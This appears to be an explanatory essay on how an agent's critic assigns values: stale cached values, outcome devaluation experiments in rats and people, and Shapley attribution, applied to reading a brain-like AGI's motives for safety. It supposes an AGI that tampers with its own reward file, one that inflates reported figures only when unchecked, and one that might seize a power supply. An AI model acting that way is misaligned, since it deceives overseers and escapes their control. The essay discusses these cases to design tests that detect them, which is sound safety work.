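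Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in another of their games, a maze containing keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys it already had. Sometimes the agent tried to collect these too, and spent the rest of the game trying while chests remained unopened.

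Some detours for keys are reasonable because, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains, picking up several keys on one trip can save time on later chests. An agent that wants only chests therefore behaves much like one that also wants keys in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the difference becomes obvious with 10 keys and 3 chests. The maze result is good evidence that a means can take over an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show what value the critic gave to keys. An actor can pursue something its critic doesn't value, as the CoinRun agents did.

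Language models may carry over such attachments from training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent succeeded every time at fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. In other tests, goal-like objects influenced its behaviour even though they were useless for the task. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

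Another difficulty for Byrnes's hope is that the innate drives may never supply rewards to support a value for flourishing that engineers set by hand. The cake, by contrast, keeps its value because every cake brings a reward of 10. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving a learner different starting values can have the same effect on its learning as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So if a textbook agent went on learning from its old rewards, a one-off edit would probably change its behaviour for a while and then wear off. Engineers would have to hold the value of flourishing in place while the AGI went on learning.

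Separate critic heads for each drive wouldn't show which things are means to something else, because hunger would explain the value of both the key and the cake. As an alternative, the withdrawn passage suggested tagging each valued concept with a record of where its value came from. Byrnes offered this only as a brainstorm and didn't know whether it could work.

As a more practical check, engineers could prompt the agent to think about a means that no longer serves its end, such as a key that fits no lock, and look at the value its critic assigns. If the value drops to about 0, the agent wanted the key only for what it could open. If it stays high, the agent may have come to want keys for their own sake, or its critic may still be assigning the value it learned when keys opened doors.

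## What happens when a stored value is out of date?

A critic's scores come from past experience, so they can be wrong about the present. An agent may keep valuing a key because its critic hasn't learned that the lock is gone. Researchers call a stored estimate like this a cached value. The agent looks it up instead of recalculating it, which is quick, but the score stays the same when circumstances change.

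Suppose the agent from the key, door and cake example eats some cake in another room and falls ill. Its critic soon gives cake a value of −10. The agent hasn't been back to the key or the door, though, so their values are still 8.1 and 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, temporal-difference learning corrects them like this, provided the agent keeps making the trip:

| | Key | Door | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
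| After the illness | 8.1 | 9 | −10 |
| After 1 trip | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |
| After 2 trips | 4.05 | −4.5 | −10 |
| After 3 trips | 0 | −6.75 | −10 |
| After 4 trips | −3.04 | −7.88 | −10 |

On the first trip, the key leads to a door that still has a value of 9, so the agent finds no error to correct in the key's value. That value takes four trips to turn negative. An agent that used its world model could predict that the key leads to the door and the door to the cake. It could then calculate a planned value for the key, 0.9 × 0.9 × (−10) = −8.1, without taking a step.

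### Does a rat know that its food has gone bad?

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to find out which kind of value an animal is acting on:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets unattractive. They let the rat eat pellets until it is full, or they give it some pellets and then make it sick with lithium chloride.
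3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The most important part of the test is that the lever gives no pellets. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now gives it something nasty. Without them, it will press less only if it can combine two things it learned separately: that the lever gives pellets, and that pellets are now bad.

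Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran an early version of this experiment in 1981. Their rats got two kinds of food, one by pressing a lever and the other for free. The researchers then paired one food with illness, choosing the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. Rats whose earned food was paired with illness pressed the lever less than the others did. Both groups had been ill and now disliked one of the foods, so general queasiness can't explain the difference. The rats apparently knew which food the lever produced.

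A year later Adams found that practice could undo this. He gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the pellets unattractive. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less than a control group whose pellets had not been changed, but the rats with 500 did not. Psychologists call this behaviour a habit, meaning that the lever itself triggers the press, whatever the rat now thinks of the pellets.

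If the lightly trained rats still had a high cached value for pressing, someone reading that value would expect them to press more than they did. The same value would correctly predict what the overtrained rats did, but it would wrongly suggest that they still wanted pellets.

### Two ways to value a lever press

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain calculates both cached and planned values, and acts on whichever is more reliable at the moment. Planning makes good use of a little experience, because learning that pellets cause illness changes every plan that ends in pellets. But looking several steps ahead takes effort, and errors in the world model add up. Cached values start out unreliable, since each one depends on others that are still changing, but they improve with practice and take almost no effort to look up. So planning should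 control new behaviour, and cached values should take over once the animal has practised enough.

The theory also predicts that actions close to the reward will stay flexible for longer, since the animal has to look only one step ahead. Bernard Balleine, who worked with Dickinson, had already seen something like this. His rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but they mostly didn't push the flap.

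In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes objects to the usual distinction between planning, which uses a world model, and habits, which don't. He argues that a habit is a thought too, and that every thought is a state of the world model. When he walks to the shelf for candy, he is normally thinking about both the walk and the candy, and the candy makes the thought appealing. After enough trips, the thought of walking to the shelf acquires positive valence on its own, and he may find himself there without knowing why.

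In his version, engineers who prompt an AGI to think about an action alone will read out the action's cached value. If they prompt it to think about the action together with its result, the score can reflect what it now thinks of the result. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the AGI's behaviour depends on whether the result comes to mind.

### Habits are surprisingly hard to produce in people

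If practice reliably turned plans into habits, engineers could guess which of an AGI's values were likely to be stale by checking how often it had performed each action. The evidence that practice does this in humans is poor. For years the only demonstration was a 2009 study of 31 people by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. People with three days of practice kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of practice cut back.

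Five later attempts all failed, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*:

| What people worked for | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
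| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, a signal warned that a shock was coming to the left or right wrist, and the participant could cancel it by pressing a pedal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The response rate to that wrist's signal fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other wrist, and longer training made no reliable difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely, and in both, three days of practice left people about as flexible as one day did.

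Some of these tasks gave people a choice of responses, and rats with a choice also stay flexible after long training. Having a choice can't be the whole explanation, because the snack experiments made only one key available at a time. De Wit and colleagues also point out that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one, and that more practice might have produced one.

Another possibility is that people had formed habits but overrode them. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned which response went with each of four symbols, then had to unlearn two of them. People who had practised for four days made more of the old responses than people who had practised once, but only when they had to answer quickly.

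Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also ran their own version of the snack task with 107 students, replacing the snacks with money and devaluing one reward by turning it into a loss. Again, longer practice didn't produce more habits, and if anything it produced fewer. Forty of the 52 students who practised for three days clearly adjusted their behaviour, compared with 31 of the 55 who practised for one day.

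Many apparent habits in earlier studies may not have been habits. A person who is full of M&Ms may still want to win some for later. In data from two of those studies, people who still liked the "devalued" snack changed their behaviour less. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so still liking the snack probably explains some of the continued pressing, but not most of it. Before engineers call an AGI's stored value out of date, they should check that they really did make the outcome worse from the AGI's point of view.

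Researchers have had some success more recently. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone game made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude between 30% and 50% of participants. But in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did not detect habits with the other standard test, in which a response that used to earn the reward now prevents it.

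The link between habits and cached values is also weaker than Daw's theory suggests. Researchers can estimate from people's choices how much they rely on planning and how much on cached values. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who planned more adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on cached values was unrelated to how well people adjusted. In the phone game, people who relied more on cached values were more flexible.

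How often a person has practised an action is a poor guide to whether they are acting on a stale value, and flexible behaviour doesn't show that they have no stale value. A readout might do better than a behavioural test, since it could show a high cached value even while the agent was overriding it. This matters because the agent could still act on that value when in a hurry.

### Sugar water for a thirsty rat

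Planning can also go wrong when the agent predicts the outcome correctly but uses an out-of-date value for it. Dickinson and Balleine showed this with hungry rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain so that neither delivered anything. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them something to drink.

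Other rats had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the experiment, with no lever or chain in the cage. In the test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had needed to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

Something similar happens with illness. Balleine and Dickinson let rats press a lever for a sugar solution and then made them ill, either immediately, which normally creates an aversion, or after a delay too long to create one. They then gave each rat either the solution or plain water to drink, and tested it with a lever that no longer delivered the solution. Only rats that had been ill immediately and had then tasted the solution again pressed less. For the rats that had been ill immediately but drank only water, the illness had changed how the solution would taste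 but not yet how hard they worked for it.

Dickinson had the same experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece of the fruit in his mouth.

A reading of Dickinson's valence that morning would have shown a strong, genuine desire for watermelon. It would have correctly predicted his walk to the stalls, but been badly wrong about what he would do there. Engineers might see the same thing in an AGI whose built-in rewards had just changed. The AGI could describe its plan accurately and pursue it sincerely, then abandon it at the last step.

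In an odd exception, some researchers found that thirsty rats didn't need special experience if the sugar water was weak enough. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that very dilute sugar water tastes like ordinary water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. So whether a value is up to date can depend on what the agent considers similar, and outsiders may not know what it considers similar.

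### The rats that ran to the salt

Rats can sometimes update a value at once, with no new experience of the outcome. Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who also worked with Berridge.) They put 12 rats, one at a time, in a cage where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. A few seconds after the lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, whether or not the rat had pressed the lever.

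The rats hated this. They soon learned to turn away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A lever on the other side of the cage signaled sugar water, and the rats sniffed and nibbled it. They ignored a third lever that signaled nothing.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that imitate severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever slid out again, this time with no salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no keener than before on the sugar lever and still ignored the third one, so the injections hadn't just made them more excited about levers in general.

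The change didn't depend on finding out that salt now tasted good, because the rats had their first taste only later that day. Tasting it didn't make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, once their salt levels were back to normal, the lever had lost most of its appeal.

A cached value can't explain this, since everything the rats had learned about that lever was bad. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which a factor κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body. In its simplest form, leaving out later rewards, the cue's current pull is

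learned value + log κ

Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1. Normally κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull is also −1. If salt deficiency raises κ to 10, the pull becomes −1 + 2.3 = +1.3. Multiplying the learned value by κ, as with the factor that might help explain addiction, would instead give −10 and make the lever more repulsive.

This fits the result, but only if κ goes up for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain tells them apart. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats had stored the *sensation* of saltiness along with the lever, separately from how unpleasant it was. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* builds bodily need into the learning algorithm more directly, with a term that tracks how far the body is from its ideal state.

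In Byrnes's more mechanical explanation, one of the Thought Assessors predicts salt. When the lever appears, that assessor sends the same prediction whether or not the rat is short of salt. The rat's response differs because its steering circuits have an innate rule, roughly that the current thought gets positive valence if the body needs salt and salt is on its way. Evolution would favor such a rule because salt deficiency can kill an animal before it learns by trial and error.

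Byrnes thinks timing is the main reason an innate rule about thirst didn't help the rats with the sugar water. The salt arrived at the moment the lever went back into the wall, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk across the cage and open a flap. He suggests that predictions of bodily events like tasting salt fade quickly when the event is more than a few seconds or steps away, while the critic's prediction of valence reaches much further ahead. The lever press was therefore too early to trigger such a bodily prediction, and so was Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stall.

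Balleine's flap supports this, and so does a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague. One group of rats got salt water by pressing a lever and plain water for free, while the other group got plain water by pressing and salt water for free. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed more, by the same amount. If the rats had been working for salt, the first group should have pressed more than the second. Byrnes thinks just being in a cage where salt had often appeared triggered the prediction, so the steering circuits encouraged whatever the rats were thinking of doing, including pressing the lever.

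This is a good explanation of a strange result, though Byrnes admits that he can't rule out others. For example, the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and learned from faintly salty food that salt is good when they lack it. Byrnes also revised the timing argument in January 2026. After Dickinson had gagged, even the distant idea of watermelon would presumably have made him feel sick, so some bodily predictions in humans must reach further ahead than Byrnes first suggested.

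The salt experiment suggests that collecting scores, however many, is not enough to learn what an agent wants. Before the injections, a complete record of a rat's valence would have accurately shown only aversion to the salt lever, but anyone using it to predict what the rat would want the next day would have been wrong. Reading the critic alone that day might not have helped either, because in Byrnes's account the critic's guess could have stayed negative while the steering circuits overrode it.

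Engineers would have a big advantage over Robinson and Berridge because they would have written the AGI's innate rules. Suppose one rule makes charging rewarding when the battery is nearly empty, but the battery has never dropped below half. The AGI's scores for taking over a power supply might look harmless. The engineers wouldn't find the problem in those old scores, but they could find it by reading the rule and then lowering the battery level in a test.

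### Knowing about cocaine

An agent can also know something that its critic hasn't learned. Byrnes uses himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine, but he is confident it would give him very intense feelings and has read papers on how it acts in the brain. Yet when he imagines taking some, the thought is mostly neutral, because his critic hardly responds to the feelings his world model predicts.

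He thinks this is because the critic learns strongly from first-hand experience and only weakly from being told things. People get addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about it. So a brain-like AGI won't necessarily pursue whatever its world model predicts will bring the most reward.

Old fears can similarly persist despite good information. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes retells a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a teenager. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. Burns was terrified for around 15 minutes, then suddenly felt fine, and afterwards he loved working up there. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem eventually overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and that this trained the predictor that had been producing it. He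 calls this speculation on top of speculation.

The gap between knowing and wanting is sometimes narrower. A reader pointed out that an AI playing a video game will avoid an enemy it has never met if it can predict that the enemy will make it lose. The prediction is enough because the AI already values winning. Cocaine is different because it produces a new feeling, which isn't connected to anything Byrnes already values much. A person who badly wanted to feel intense pleasure might find the idea of cocaine quite appealing without having tried it.

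For an AGI, the worrying equivalent of cocaine is tampering with its own reward. Suppose it knows that editing a certain file would give it an enormous reward, but it has never done so, and the thought scores close to 0. That score is a fair guide to what the AGI will do next, but a poor one to what it would do after editing the file once by accident, because that single experience could raise the score even though years of reading hadn't. Engineers should therefore be careful about treating a low score as evidence that a temptation is safe.

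### How to catch a stale value

Engineers could test an AGI with a version of outcome devaluation. They would change what an outcome is worth, then compare the critic's score for the steps leading to it with a score recomputed from the world model.

Suppose the solar-cell AGI has one recipe that uses lead and another that uses tin. A finished cell of either kind has always earned a reward of 1. Ordering the materials comes two steps before the finished cell, so with γ = 0.9 each order has a value of 0.81. The engineers then decide that lead is too toxic, and change the reward for a lead cell to −1. They could look for stale values as follows:

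1. Make a copy of the AGI and record its critic's scores for ordering lead and ordering tin.
2. Present the copy with finished lead cells under the new reward rule, without letting it order or build any.
3. Switch off learning and record both scores again.
4. Have the world model predict what each order leads to, and add up the discounted rewards under the new rule.

| Thought | Critic, before | Critic, after | Recomputed |
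|---|---|---|---|
| Order lead | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Order tin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The critic's score for ordering lead is out of date. Tin is the control, so a gap between the critic's score for tin and the recomputed one would suggest that the engineers had the wrong discount factor or had misread the world model. For the reward file, the gap would be in the opposite direction from lead's, because the critic's score would be near 0 and the recomputed score very high.

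The prediction in step 4 has to run all the way to the reward. If the engineers looked only one step ahead and used the critic's score for building a lead cell, which is still 0.9, they would get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and conclude that nothing was wrong. The recomputed score also depends on the AGI's own beliefs. If the AGI doesn't know that its supplier has stopped selling tin, both scores for ordering tin will be 0.81 and both will be out of date.

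The snack experiments suggest that the engineers should check step 2 separately, by confirming that the copy's score for a finished lead cell has fallen. They should also repeat the test in different states, such as with a low battery, because the salt-starved rats changed their behaviour without any change in what they had learned.

They could then let the original AGI and the copy choose between the recipes, once with plenty of time and once in a hurry. If the copy orders tin when it has time to think and lead when it doesn't, the stale value is still there and the copy is overriding it. If it orders lead both times, the stale value is probably determining its choice.

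A gap might also mean that the AGI has come to value ordering lead for its own sake, like the agent that still wants a key with no lock. To tell this apart from an out-of-date value, the engineers could switch learning back on in the copy and have it place some orders and build the cells. If the value is only out of date, it should fall over the next few rounds, as the key's did. If it stays high, either something else is rewarding the orders or the critic has stopped learning about them.

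## Can the value of a thought be divided among its concepts?

The critic gives one score to a whole thought, but a thought usually involves several concepts. If an AGI's score for "order lead for the next batch" looks too high, engineers will want to know whether the lead, the ordering or the batch is responsible. This would be easy if the values of concepts added up, and Byrnes thinks they roughly do.

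### Adding up the parts

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he treats a thought as a set of small interlocking pieces, each with its own valence:

valence of a thought ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the learned value of the first concept and w₁ is how prominent that concept is in the thought. His example is a teddy bear on a bed. Suppose "teddy bear" has a value of +0.6 and a weight of 0.5, "things on my bed" has a value of −0.2 and a weight of 0.3, and "fuzzy things" has a value of +0.4 and a weight of 0.2. The thought then scores 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.08 = +0.32.

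The weights depend on what the person is paying attention to, so engineers would need to know which concepts are active and how strongly.

Byrnes describes a thought's total value both as additive and as a kind of weighted average. If someone notices a small extra benefit (+0.2) in a plan they already like (+0.8), adding the two raises the plan's value to 1.0, while an equally weighted average lowers it to 0.5. Anyone forecasting an AGI's choices would have to find out which is closer to the truth.

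### Liking the end of something bad

Thoughts about opposing or ending something are the obvious counterexamples. A person who dislikes Hamas may be strongly motivated by the thought of fighting against Hamas, although under the formula a disliked concept should make the thought less appealing. (Byrnes invites readers with other politics to swap in another example.) The same problem arises with "X is about to end", "X is false" and "people I can't stand are really into X".

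Byrnes has two replies. One is that the real concepts are subtler than the words suggest. "Hamas" has negative valence for this person, but "Hamas as the target of my righteous anger" is a separate concept with positive valence, and this second concept makes the thought appealing.

The other reply is in a footnote to *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. Someone who loves the moon hates the idea of a supervillain blowing it up. Byrnes suggests that this thought has two steps, first the moon present and then the moon absent, and that the change reverses the sign of the moon's value. He connects this loosely to temporal-difference learning, where the error depends on the value after a step minus the value before it. If the moon is worth +5 and its absence 0, losing it scores 0 − 5 = −5. If a disease is worth −4 and its absence 0, getting rid of it scores 0 − (−4)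 = +4.

This second reply covers only some of the cases, because nothing disappears when a person learns that people they can't stand are fans of X. The reply also makes the order of events matter. "The disease ends" and "the disease comes back" involve mostly the same concepts, so engineers who logged which concepts were active, but not when, couldn't tell which score to expect.

The first reply's weakness is that it covers every case. Three concepts can form seven combinations, including each concept alone. If every combination can be its own concept, seven values will fit any seven scores perfectly, and the model predicts nothing about them. One reader made this objection in the comments, saying that Byrnes had built a new family of concepts after the fact and had given little reason to think that a suitable family would always exist.

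Byrnes replied that he had deliberately not justified this part and that the reader had every right to be sceptical. The rest of his series hardly relies on it, apart from a passage about brainstorming. He would bet that a weaker claim still holds, perhaps that valence is approximately linear under certain circumstances. He won't publish more detail because he thinks it would do much more to help people build AGI than to make it safe. His reason is understandable, but without that detail nobody else can check the model as he has stated it.

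Engineers could make the additive model testable by listing the concepts before they look at any scores. They would identify the concepts from activity in the world model, estimate a value for each from half of the recorded thoughts, and then predict the scores of new combinations in the other half. If they had to add a new concept every time a prediction failed, the additive model would be wrong for that AGI, or at least useless.

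### A fair share for each concept

When parts don't simply add up, people often divide the total with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out a team's winnings. Players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total changes when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining.

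*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has two, and winning a vote takes a majority. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two seats.

Shapley values always add up to the total score minus the score with no players. Players who contribute equally to every possible team get equal shares, and a player who never changes the score gets 0. No other way of dividing the total meets these conditions and also ensures that, when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

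Suppose an AGI's critic scores the concepts "disease" and "ending" at −4 and −1 on their own, but scores the thought of a disease ending at +3. If "disease" joins first, it changes the score by −4. If it joins second, it raises the score from −1 to +3, a change of +4. Its Shapley value is therefore 0. "Ending" contributes −1 if it joins first and 3 − (−4) = 7 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.

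These shares add up correctly, but someone who saw only them would think the AGI didn't care about disease. They would be right about a different AGI, one that is indifferent to disease and likes anything that ends:

| | AGI that hates disease | AGI that likes endings |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "disease" | −4 | 0 |
| Score for "ending" | −1 | +3 |
| Score for both together | +3 | +3 |
| Shapley value of "disease" | 0 | 0 |
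| Shapley value of "ending" | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | 8 | 0 |

They differ in the last row. The interaction is the score for both concepts together, minus the score for each alone, plus the score for neither (0 here). For the first AGI it is 3 − (−4) − (−1) + 0 = 8, larger than any of the four scores.

The same thing happens with the solar-cell AGI that lies only when nobody will check. With a true, unchecked report as the baseline, the Shapley value of inflating the figure is −0.45, the same misleading average as before. The interaction between inflating and checking is −1.1, which reflects the AGI's fear of getting caught.

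So engineers should report interactions too, but there are many. A thousand concepts have 499,500 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more concepts. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since 20 concepts already have more than a million subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this computation by training one network to estimate the score for any subset of features and another to output the Shapley values directly. They prove that the second network can give exact values if it is flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. Training rarely guarantees that, and a faster method would still give only one number per concept, without showing how concepts interact.

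### Compared with what?

A Shapley value also depends on how we define a concept's absence. The usual method is to average the critic's scores over the situations the agent normally encounters, so a concept gets credit for moving the score away from that average.

This can make useful information look bad. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent playing a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the code is two letters long and each letter is A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. This clue helps it choose its next guess, but the clue gets a large negative share of the critic's score because another possible clue would have been better. If no letters had been right, the agent would have known that the code was BB.

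An AGI's log could create the same confusion. Suppose a plan that involves asking a human for help scores +0.5. The concept of asking for help may appear to lower the score if the other plans in the log average +0.7, and to raise it if they average +0.3, even though the critic hasn't changed.

In noughts and crosses, dividing the critic's score among the squares reveals nothing when both players are perfect. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) give this example in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Every game ends in a draw, so the critic always outputs 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. Even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block a third to avoid losing, the squares with those two marks get 0.

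Their simple grid world has the opposite problem. The best move is always north, so knowing its vertical position never changes what the agent does. Yet that position gets a share of −0.5 in the lower squares, because those squares are further from the goal. Beechey and colleagues conclude that applying Shapley values to a value function explains the function's predictions, but not the agent's behaviour or performance.

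A valence readout is meant to explain the score, so this objection doesn't rule it out, but it suggests dividing up the *difference* between two options instead. In noughts and crosses, blocking scores 0 and failing to block scores −1, and this method would credit that gap to the opponent's marks. Other researchers explain the actor directly. For example, *ReShap* (2026) uses Shapley values for the features behind an agent's actions to build a simpler, more readable copy of its policy.

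### Concepts that always occur together

Even if values do add up, engineers may not be able to work out what they are. Suppose two concepts are always either both present or both absent, with equal prominence. Their contribution to the score is

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

where x is 1 when they are present and 0 otherwise, and w₁ and w₂ now stand for what each concept adds. The scores fix the sum of w₁ and w₂ but say nothing about either one alone. If the sum is 2, the values might be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, or 100 and −98. Recording more thoughts of the same kind won't help. A regression program may still print a definite answer, often by splitting the value evenly, which makes this easy to miss.

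In CoinRun, it makes no difference how a critic divides the value between the coin and the end wall until someone moves the coin.

Shapley values don't solve this, and two ways of calculating them give different answers. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car passes two road signs. The first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The critic's scores are 8 at the first sign and 9 at the second, so the average is 8.5. Either the direction or the distance is enough to tell which sign the car is at, so each gets half of the difference from the average, which is −0.25 at the first sign and +0.25 at the second. The direction would get this credit even if the critic ignored it.

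The alternative is to mix features from different situations, for example by giving the critic a sign with a left arrow and a distance of 10 miles. A feature that doesn't affect the critic's output then gets a share of 0, as it should. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this method because the car never encounters such a sign, so the critic's response is hard to interpret.

For safety, though, the strange combinations are often the ones that matter. A supervisor wants to know what an AGI will do when honesty and approval conflict, even if they never did in training. The best approach is probably to create real situations where they conflict, or failing that, to prompt the AGI to imagine some, and to treat its scores as rough.

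### How concepts get their values

The way a critic learns affects how it divides credit between concepts. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule for animals that see or hear several signals at once:

change in Vᵢ = α(λ − total V of all signals present)

Here Vᵢ is the value of one signal, λ (lambda) is the size of the outcome, such as a food pellet, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is a prediction error, as in temporal-difference learning but without the term for the next step. The rule uses the same error to correct the value of every signal present. It assumes that values add up, as Byrnes does.

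Learning from the error in the total prediction explains an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a noise fully predicts a shock. The experimenter then adds a light, so that the noise and light come together before the shock. The total prediction is already right, so the error is 0 and the rat learns almost nothing about the light. If the noise and light had been together from the beginning, they would have shared the value. Leon Kamin reported this effect in rats in the late 1960s. It may be less dependable than textbooks suggest, since Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it in rodents in 2016.

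Blocking could produce an AGI like the one in the solar-cell example. Suppose the AGI is first caught making various careless mistakes and gets a reward of −1 each time, so "getting caught" acquires a value of −1. Later its supervisors also catch it inflating figures, and it gets −1 for that too. "Getting caught" already predicts the whole penalty, so "inflating the figure" keeps a value of 0. If the AGI had been new to both concepts, each might have ended up at −0.5.

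A larger penalty for lying would help. If the penalty is 1 for getting caught in a careless mistake and 2 for getting caught lying, the only values that fit both cases are −1 for getting caught and −1 for lying. This assumes that the AGI has no other concept that could account for part of the penalty, such as "getting caught in a lie".

That loophole is the same as Byrnes's first reply, and psychologists know it well. Animals can learn that a light or a tone alone means food, but that the two together mean no food. No pair of values can produce this, because two positive numbers can't add up to 0. The standard fix is to add a third signal for the combination, with a negative value.

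Credit also depends on timing, because Byrnes's basic rule is that whatever thought is active when the error arrives gets the credit. If the AGI thinks of inflating a figure and only afterwards of getting caught, temporal-difference learning will pass some of the bad value back to the earlier thought, and blocking won't prevent this. The rule can also give credit to the wrong thought. If a stranger punches someone in the back while they are thinking about last night's television, the rule would make the programme unpleasant to think about. Byrnes suggests that the brain usually avoids this by shifting attention to the pain before it learns.

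Food poisoning doesn't fit the basic rule, because the sickness can come hours after the meal. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brain connects the two. They gave mice a sweet grape drink and, 30 minutes later, an injection that made them ill. Two days later, mice that had never tasted grape before the experiment avoided the drink, while mice that had already drunk it safely on four days still preferred it to water.

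The researchers also recorded from neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats. The new flavour, grape, activated 34% of them, compared with 11% for water. Most of the grape neurons went quieter after the mice stopped drinking, so the simplest explanation, that they keep firing until the sickness arrives, is ruled out. The grape neurons became active again when the researchers stimulated the hindbrain neurons that signal sickness. Those that responded most to this signal responded more strongly to grape two days later.

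This is good evidence that the brain can reactivate an earlier experience to give it credit. A brain-like AGI might do something similar. Engineers who matched each change in the critic to what the AGI was thinking about at that moment could then attribute the change to the wrong concept, unless they also recorded which experiences the AGI had reactivated.

The result for the safe, familiar drink is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The mice had no reason to expect sickness from it, so the prediction error should have been at least as large as for the new drink, yet they learned hardly any aversion to it. Giving familiar flavours a smaller learning rate could repair the rule.

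Some links are also easier to learn than others. Rats readily learn that a sound predicts a shock or that a taste predicts nausea, but not that a sound predicts nausea or that a taste predicts a shock. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea gets information about tastes but not about sounds. If so, a value of 0 for some concept might mean only that the predictor never received information about that concept.

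### Dividing up the scores of real critics

Chess is a good test of the additive model because people already have values for the pieces. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), researchers tried to predict the output of AlphaZero's critic from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They fitted the weights to 100,000 positions. After 128,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn.

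They also used broader concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The overall value of the pieces started to influence AlphaZero's critic after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did so from about 32,000. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to describe a critic in human concepts. But sensible weights don't prove that the sum captures everything, because a regression finds the best weights whether or not the parts act separately.

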